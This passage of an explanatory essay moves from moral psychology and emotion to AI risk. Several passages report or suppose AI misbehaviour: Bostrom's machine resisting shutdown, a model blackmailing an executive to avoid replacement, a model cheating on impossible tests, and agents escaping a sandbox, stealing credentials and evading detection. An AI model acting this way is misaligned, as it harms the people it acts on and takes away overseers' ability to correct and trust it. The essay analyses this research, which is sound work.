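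Cholbi also argued that the patients have trouble working out what others believe, and so may be unreliable about their own beliefs. Roskies replied that the patients have trouble recognising other people's emotions, not their beliefs. They pass the standard tests of whether someone understands that another person can have a false belief.

Roskies proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep using them. This would explain why EVR could still say how people should behave, while Anderson's two patients, injured as infants, could not. In the undamaged brain, a pathway runs from moral judgement to emotion and motivation, and an injury can cut it. Roskies concludes that moral judgements cause motivation, but that motivation is not part of the judgement itself.

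However, the patients' unusual answers to Koenigs's trolley dilemmas cast doubt on the claim that their moral judgements are normal. They presumably still think slavery is wrong, so the change may affect only some judgements. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that when deciding what to do, the patients form weaker judgements than other people about what they should do. These judgements motivate them less, so they act on their desire for bigger and quicker rewards instead. If Leary is right, the patients are not exceptions to internalism.

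The evidence that people like EVR lack moral motivation is also thin. Sweating is a poor measure of motivation, since a surgeon can be calm and still want very much to save her patient. Most of EVR's failures were imprudent rather than immoral. He took hours to choose a restaurant, so he had trouble with decisions in general and is not a clear case of indifference to morality.

Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet done the best tests. An experimenter might ask patients whether they ought to help a particular stranger, then let them press buttons to earn money for themselves or for him. A patient who said she ought to help, but worked hard for her own pay and never pressed for the stranger, would be a much better counterexample than EVR.

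Some internalists already allow for such a patient. They accept that a person can make moral judgements without being motivated by them, provided that she once had moral motivation or that most people in her community have it. Faraci and McPherson imagine a man who grows up without any ethical concepts and then joins a society that has them. He learns when other people say "ought" but never feels moved by it. We might doubt that he is making moral judgements and think that he is only reporting what other people call right. On this version of internalism, an adult could keep her moral understanding after losing the motivation, but someone who never had the motivation might never acquire the understanding.

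### Psychopathy and moral rationalism

Moral rationalists hold that the requirements of morality are requirements of reason, so a person who doesn't care about them is making some kind of mistake. In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that psychopathic people are a threat to this view. In outline:

1. If immorality were a failure of reason, people who are persistently indifferent to morality should reason badly.
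2. Psychopathic people are indifferent to morality, but they reason about as well as other people.
3. What they lack is normal emotion.
4. So morality depends on emotion and not on reason alone.

The claim that psychopathic people reason well is open to challenge. Their IQs are close to average, but so were those of many patients who, like EVR, could not run their own lives. It is not obvious that a man who keeps losing good jobs and going back to prison for petty thefts is reasoning well. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopathic people's practical reasoning is impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality as well as anyone else can.

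This reply does not work for everyone. A callous estate agent who never cheats his clients, because he might get caught, is very good at getting what he wants. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If the rationalist calls the estate agent irrational merely because he doesn't care about others, she has assumed what she was supposed to prove.

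Jeanette Kennett defended rationalism in 2002 by comparing psychopathic people with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling but are very conscientious, sometimes because they think explicitly about what is fair. Kennett argued that empathy therefore can't be essential to moral concern. Her example is the closest real case to Kant's philanthropist, but someone who doesn't notice that his friend is upset may care a great deal once she tells him, so his conscience may still depend on emotion. *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (Kennett 2006) concludes that rationalist accounts are perfectly compatible with the evidence from psychopathy.

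Psychopathic people's moral judgements may not be genuine. Most children think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that psychopathic people are less able to make this distinction. If so, they may call an assault "wrong" just as a tourist calls a gesture rude because a guidebook lists it as rude. They would then not be counterexamples to internalism, because they would not be sincerely judging the assault wrong. But if they failed to learn the distinction because their emotions are shallow, Nichols could still say that moral judgement depends on emotion.

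Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists should concede part of this. Drawing on Damasio's work, he argues that emotions help people respond to reasons. This view would save rationalism but make reason and emotion harder to separate, because someone without the right emotions would not respond properly to some reasons. It does not support keeping anger, though, because psychopathic people still have anger and it does not make them moral.

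### Stopping, interrupting and ranking goals

These arguments are all about what moves people to do what they think is right, but a mind with no interest in morality would still have to decide what to do next. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence research, considered this problem in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking, unlike a computer program, serves many motives at once.

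Simon assumed that a mind has many needs but can do only one or a few things at a time, so it has to know when to stop. It can stop when it has reached a goal or come close enough, when it has spent too long, or when it has tried several methods and failed. We might call the last two impatience and discouragement. The mind must also be able to drop what it is doing when something more urgent comes up, and Simon connected emotion mainly with these interruptions.

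Suppose a woman filling in a tax form has 50 other things that might need her attention, and it takes her two seconds to consider each. If she checked them all every two minutes, she would spend 100 seconds checking and have only 20 seconds left for the form. It is much more efficient to work on the form until an alarm interrupts her. When she smells smoke, her heart pounds, she forgets about the form and looks for the fire.

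This is a good argument that any mind with many goals and little time needs some way of interrupting itself, but it doesn't show that the interruption has to be an emotion. A hospital pager, which has no feelings, can interrupt a doctor's lunch and show her which patient is most urgent. The argument gives even less support to the need for anger in particular. Anger makes people attend to an insult, but a calm thought that someone had treated them badly would do the same if it came at the right moment.

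In *Emotional control* (2011), the physicist Claudius Gros argues that any advanced intelligence may need emotional control to choose its short-term goals. In practice, a mind never has enough information, time or computing power to work out which course of action would be best over its whole life. Gros thinks that emotions provide an approximate solution by determining what a person tries to achieve at a given moment. For example, a father playing chess against a stranger tries to win, but his feelings for his small daughter may lead him to try to lose to her without letting her notice.

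Gros uses "emotional control" to mean the action of neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, which spread through large areas of the brain and change how readily cells respond. For example, they can shift an animal from concentrating on one task to exploring its surroundings. He leaves aside what emotions feel like.

Gros (2021) gives a simple model in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*. An agent can play chess, play Go or join a chat. After each activity, it rates the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the agent's chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The agent's "character" is the mix of experiences it prefers, and the agent changes how often it chooses each activity until its experiences match that mix.

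Suppose 60% of its Go games and 20% of its chess games are challenging, and it wants half of its games to be challenging. If it plays only these two games and a share *q* of them are Go, it needs

0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.5

so *q* is 0.75, and it should play three games of Go for every game of chess.

Nothing in this model resembles jealousy or a wish for revenge, and Gros says that the criteria need not resemble human emotions. In an earlier paper, *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009), he expected synthetic emotions to be "quite alien" to ours. The agent's boredom is a score that affects what the agent does next. It hardly counts as an emotion by the definition given earlier, since it involves no change in a body and no readiness to act.

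Gros's argument that exact calculation is impossible is convincing, but it shows only that a mind needs shortcuts. To show that the shortcuts must be emotional, he relies largely on the observation that the most intelligent animals also seem to have the most varied emotions. But intelligent animals also tend to have complicated social lives, which could explain both their intelligence and their range of emotions. In the 2009 paper, he also proposes that an angry person learns from the reward of becoming less angry, but acknowledges that no direct clinical evidence supports the general hypothesis behind this.

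### Whether the brain has separate emotional and cognitive parts

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argued in *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (2008) that brain areas do not divide neatly into emotional and cognitive ones. The amygdala, which many textbooks treat as emotional, also affects what people notice, and parts of the prefrontal cortex usually called cognitive also respond to rewards. In Pessoa's view, complex behaviour comes from networks of areas that work together in changing combinations, so no single area should be labelled purely emotional or cognitive. Gros accepts this view in his 2021 paper.

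If Pessoa is right, a surgeon can't remove a person's emotions by cutting out an "emotional brain" without affecting their thinking. The effects of leucotomy and ventromedial damage both fit this prediction. But two functions can share a brain area and still be separable. In mice, Lin and colleagues silenced cells in the VMHvl, a tiny area involved in both fighting and mounting, and this reduced the fighting but not the mounting.

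Pessoa's argument is also about brains that evolved. Natural selection built new abilities on top of old circuits, which may be why emotion and thinking are so entangled in people. That doesn't mean they would be entangled in every possible mind.

### Valuing things without human anger

A mind that acts on its own needs some way of deciding that one thing matters more than another. Hume, Simon and Gros each give good reasons to believe this, and patients who have lost most of their drive sit in a chair until someone speaks to them. But a mind could rank its goals without being angry or jealous. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) ask what kind of psychology a general intelligence needs beyond a general motivational mechanism. They complain that researchers seldom address this question explicitly, and answer it vaguely when they do.

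Anger might still be necessary for intelligence if nothing else could have the same effect. According to the bargaining theory, anger makes other people treat the angry person better. But a wholesaler can get shopkeepers to pay on time without anger, through a rule that any shop two months behind on its payments gets no more deliveries. For people, anger may be quicker and more convincing than a rule, because it is hard to fake or switch off. That is a reason to think anger is useful to humans, but it doesn't show that intelligence depends on it.

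A mind that ranked its goals without anger could still be harmful. Neither Simon's interruptions nor Gros's "character" determines which goals a mind has, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The wholesaler's rule would also cut off a shopkeeper who had fallen behind on her payments because she was in hospital. An angry supplier might relent when he heard why, but the rule would still apply unless someone had cared enough about people like her to write in an exception.

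## Artificial systems that did not evolve

A computer program has no ancestors that fought over food, territory or mates. If human anger and the wish to dominate come from evolution, engineers might be able to build an intelligent system that never had either. Artificial systems are also easier to experiment on than patients. A researcher can change one pattern of activity inside a program, run the same test hundreds of times, and then restore the original program.

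### Intelligence as a means

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people who fear an AI takeover are confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. In outline:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it does not supply the goal.
2. Natural selection gave animals their goals, such as survival, and made some of them seek dominance.
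3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI system will not try to dominate anyone unless people give it that goal.

Zador and LeCun think that people link intelligence to the drive for dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social power. The link looks weaker in other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so intelligence can't explain the difference in behavior. They suggest that testosterone is a more important factor. They offer these as informal observations, not measurements, and they give no evidence for their claim that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

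The elephant example supports the first two steps. The conclusion is less secure, because it assumes that only natural selection or a deliberate choice could make a machine seek control over people. A machine might also seek control because control helps it achieve another goal. Competition between AI systems might favour selfish ones, or a system might learn human behaviour from human writing.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain researcher, makes a similar argument about the brain in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). The neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up about 70% of the human brain, learns a model of the world. Hawkins compares this model to a map, which can guide a merchant or an invading army but has no wishes of its own. Fear, aggression and other drives come mainly from older regions underneath. Engineers could therefore copy what the neocortex does and leave out most of the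 rest. Hawkins accepts that an intelligent machine would still need goals but thinks its designers could choose them.

Human brains don't divide as neatly as Hawkins's account of people suggests. EVR's injury was largely in the neocortex, yet it seems to have affected how he valued his options. This is less of a problem for Hawkins's claim about machines, since engineers need not copy the way the human neocortex connects to older regions.

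### Harm without hostility

Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals is more general than Hawkins's because it doesn't depend on how brains work. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end, so a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

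He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else might outweigh them.

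The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to make a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

So far he mostly agrees with Zador and LeCun, but his second thesis, instrumental convergence, leads him to a much less comforting conclusion. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

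Suppose a machine wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It produces a million a day, and its owners plan to switch it off after 30 days, so it can expect to produce 30 million. It could instead spend the first five days looking for a way to stop them. If it has a 10% chance of success, and success would keep it running for 1,000 days in all, the expected number of digits in millions is

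0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 995 = 122

That is about four times as many. The machine has a good reason to resist its owners, although it doesn't hate them or value its own survival as such. Bostrom compares aims like this to filling in a tax return, which people have no drive to do but which helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

If such a machine hurt someone, the harm would resemble proactive aggression without the anger or greed that often motivates it in people. A machine that behaved well only because doing so helped it calculate would stop behaving well once harming people would get it more digits.

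The example is convincing only for certain goals. A machine whose goal was to answer one question today would gain little by still existing tomorrow. But a modest goal may not always remove the reason to keep existing. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as its goals gave it no reason to stop. His argument also assumes that a system pursues its goal consistently across many situations, which not every AI system does.

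### When selection makes machines selfish

Even if AI systems did not evolve, they might start to. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: systems differ from one another, some differences make a system more likely to survive and have successors, and successors inherit many of their predecessors' features. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to produce selfish, power-seeking AI.

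Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the three conditions are too weak to support this prediction. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way. Belyaev's foxes also became friendlier under selection. Animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring in the wild, but on a farm the farmer decides which animals breed, so an animal that bites people may leave no offspring.

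Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. They also point out that AI development differs from ordinary natural selection because engineers make large, deliberate changes as well as small random ones, and companies copy good ideas from their rivals without having to inherit them.

They add that a domesticated system may still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army might select the AI systems that kill most effectively. They claim only that selection does not produce selfishness by default when people control it.

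Companies under pressure to beat their rivals might still neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators can punish careless ones. But engineers understand aeroplanes much better than large AI systems, and an AI system has many more uses, so regulators may not foresee every way it could fail. Boudry and Friederich accept these differences but don't think they would lead to selfish machines in particular, and breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes.

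A clever system might work out what its developers wanted and only pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, because a system would need to be selfish already in order to hide its selfishness. Their reply works only if selfishness has to come from selection. Bostrom's pi machine would also have a reason to look docile, since its owners are more likely to switch off a machine that worries them. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave his argument aside, so their paper addresses only one of these two routes to dangerous AI.

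They agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", and selection could then favour systems that resisted being switched off.

### The 2026 dispute over "evolvable AI"

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, mentions agents that reward and deploy themselves and programs that search for better versions of AI models. The researchers want to control replication and to change selection pressures so that deception no longer gives an advantage.

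They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to select for and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that this closely resembles his own distinction between domestic and feral systems. The two sides therefore agree about what kind of selection would be dangerous, but in a letter to the journal, Boudry objected that the other side had overstated how near such selection was.

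In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that caution can also do harm. For example, he blames excessive fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

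According to Boudry, they also argued that developers will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry again replies that dog breeders had the same limitation. But a dog does not know that its breeder is choosing which dogs to keep, whereas an AI system might be able to tell when it is being tested.

In a separate letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but want regulators to measure how far a system has moved from one to the other. A measurable threshold would give Boudry and his opponents something specific to debate, which could make the question of timing easier to settle.

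Boudry's more basic objection to many fears about AI is that an AI system's goals are narrow and temporary, whereas an evolved animal has lasting drives tied to its own survival. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He says it doesn't even deceive people in the biological sense, because its survival does not depend on whether anyone believes it.

Commenters on Boudry's essay pointed to a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. One commenter wrote that the agents exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed data, stole credentials and tried to avoid detection, all without human involvement.

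The same reader called this "functional self-preservation", but the agents may have avoided detection just to finish their task. Because they had been given a task, the attack doesn't refute Boudry's claim that these systems wait for instructions. But it fits Bostrom's point that a system can do serious damage without hostility, and it makes a system's narrow goals less reassuring, since the harm to Hugging Face didn't depend on whether the agents had a stake in their own survival.

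### Emotional patterns that arrive through text

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a frightened character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that keeps track of emotion can predict the text better. Developers later train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, but they can't specify its behavior in every situation, so it may fall back on patterns learned from human writing.

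A machine trained on human text can acquire human emotional patterns even though it did not evolve, because the people who wrote the text did. If so, we cannot safely infer that AI systems will behave differently from evolved creatures just because they did not go through natural selection.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of about 205,000.

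The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They skipped the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, because the emotion might not be clear yet. For each emotion they calculated

pattern = average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

Finally, they removed whatever the patterns shared with the main variations in the model's activity on unemotional text. This left a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, and the researchers could measure how strongly the activity pointed in that direction at any moment.

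To check that the patterns responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who said he had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weakened.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions part of this evidence. It reports a similar test of 12 emotions, using a much simpler method in which each word has a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the numbers for all the words in a story was enough to identify the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against about 8% for guessing, even though the writer of the stories was not allowed to name the emotion. So finding a pattern that matches "desperate" stories does not show that a model has anything more than a sort of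 dictionary. The Tylenol test is harder to explain this way, because almost all the words stayed the same.

The stronger evidence comes from steering experiments, in which Sofroniew and colleagues added some of a pattern to the model's activity, or subtracted it, and observed what the model did. This is a little like using light to make a mouse's VMHvl cells fire instead of only recording from them.

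In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers rated the activities with the Elo system used for chess players. If one activity's rating is *d* points above another's, the model should prefer it with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, while strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by an average of 303. If two activities started with equal ratings and only one was changed this way, the model would pick that one about 77% of the time after the "blissful" change and about 15% of the time after the "hostile" change.

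### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes two tests of bad behaviour. In the first, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that a new AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In scenarios like this one, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. The "desperate" pattern rose sharply as the model noted how little time was left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when it went back to routine emails.

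In the second test, the model had to write programs that met requirements no legitimate solution could satisfy. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure. The model then found a shortcut that worked only because the test lists had a particular mathematical property, and the pattern weakened once the shortcut passed.

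The researchers steered the model to find out whether the patterns helped cause this behaviour.

| Change to the pattern | Effect on blackmail | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" stronger | more | more |
| "Calm" stronger | less | less |
| "Calm" weaker | extreme responses | more, with emotional outbursts |
| "Angry" moderately stronger | more | not reported |
| "Angry" much stronger | told the whole company about the affair | not reported |
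| "Nervous" weaker | more | not reported |

With a very strong "angry" pattern, the model became worse at blackmail because it revealed the affair to everybody and could no longer use it as a threat. Anger can spoil people's plans in the same way. Weakening the "nervous" pattern seemed to remove some of the model's hesitation, much as psychopathic people lack some of the feelings that hold others back. This is a reason not to remove every unpleasant emotion.

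Harmful behaviour also didn't have to look emotional. The model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters when "calm" was reduced. When "desperate" was increased, it cheated about as much, but sometimes in calm, methodical language that showed no sign of desperation.

These results need some caution. Anthropic was studying its own product. It has not released the stories it used, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment on them. The blackmail test used an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way. Both tests also put the model in unusual situations with few good options.

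As Anthropic stresses, the results do not show that the model feels anything. Like the boredom of Gros's game-playing agent, the patterns fall short of full emotions, since the model has no body. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence about emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. An angry mouse's aggressive state fades over a minute or more, but the model's patterns mostly follow whatever is relevant to the words it is processing. While it writes a story, they may track a character's emotions and then return to the assistant's. The model can still draw on earlier text, so an emotion may keep affecting what it writes.

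The model also learned kinder patterns from its training text. When users described sad or frightening events, the "loving" pattern grew stronger just before the model replied. Anthropic suggests that developers could choose training text with more examples of people staying calm under pressure and responding warmly. It warns against simply training a model not to express emotion, because the underlying pattern might survive and the model learn to hide it.

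### Whether removing a trait lowers ability

If developers can weaken a harmful pattern, they also need to know whether the model still thinks as well without it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persona Vectors*, using two fairly small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied several traits, including flattery, a tendency to make things up, and "evil", which meant wanting to harm and manipulate people and so comes close to the definition of an anti-social motive.

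They instructed each model to show a trait in some conversations and to avoid it in others, and took the difference in its average activity as the trait's pattern. To weaken the trait, they subtracted some of the pattern while the model was replying:

new activity = old activity − *α* × pattern

where *α* sets the size of the change. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics.

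The models had acquired the traits through extra training on flawed material. Subtracting the pattern afterwards weakened the traits, but large subtractions also lowered the exam scores. The lower scores don't show that exam performance depends on the traits, because any large change to a network's activity may disturb other things it does, just as a large brain injury usually affects more than one function.

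The researchers got better results by adding the harmful pattern during the extra training and removing it afterwards. The added pattern already made the model fit the bad examples, so training needed to change the model less. The method, which Anthropic compared to a vaccine, kept the traits from becoming much stronger and had little effect on the exam scores.

These results support the claim that anti-social tendencies and ability can be separated, at least in small language models. But MMLU is like the tests that EVR passed, because the examiner sets every question and the model only has to choose an answer. To find out what else had changed, researchers would have to give the models long projects that required them to set their own priorities and notice their own mistakes. They would also have to check whether a model with less "evil" would still tell a user something unwelcome.

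### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that emotions may help people learn and make decisions in a way that current AI systems do not. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a man much like EVR, who lost his emotions through brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever proposed that emotions work as a built-in value function.

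A value function estimates how well things are likely to turn out from the present situation. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, then loses its queen and lowers the estimate to 20%. In simplified form, the learning signal is

δ = new estimate − old estimate = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

With a value function, a game-playing program can learn at once that its last move was bad. Without one, it would have to finish the game and then work out which of 50 moves caused the loss. A person who feels uneasy ten minutes into a bad business meeting may be getting a similar warning, years before the business fails.

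The idea is plausible, and it explains why emotion could be useful to a mind that has to learn from long projects. But it relies on evidence from patients like EVR, whose injuries may have damaged emotion and decision-making separately. Chess programs have also had value functions for decades without anything like jealousy. Sutskever said that a system could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. His account implies that an intelligent machine would benefit from some way of judging its progress, but not that it would need anger.

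A machine's designers would still have to decide what counts as going well. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain much as Hawkins does. One part learns about the world, and another, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers the learning by making some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant. He thinks people care about each other partly because inborn circuits in the steering part make other people's feelings matter to them.

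Byrnes therefore sees a danger in Hawkins's plan to leave out most of the old drives. A machine that learned as the brain does but had no social instincts might understand people very well and have no reason of its own to care what happened to them. Even though it bore them no grudge, it would feel no reluctance to harm them when that helped it reach its goals.

He goes further in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), proposing that compassion and spite come from the same circuit. Another person's pleasure is rewarding when we think of them as a friend, and their suffering is rewarding when we think of them as an enemy. In the bargaining theory's terms, the circuit would make *w* positive for friends and negative for enemies, and deleting it would leave *w* at zero for everyone.

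This worry applies mainly to machines that learn from rewards in the way Byrnes thinks the brain does. A language model can learn kind behaviour from text without an inborn circuit for it, although it may also learn spite from the same text. Designers of a brain-like machine might try to keep the circuit but prevent it from ever treating anyone as an enemy. But Byrnes's circuit is still a hypothesis, and engineers would have to find out how it distinguishes friends from enemies before they could copy only the compassionate half.
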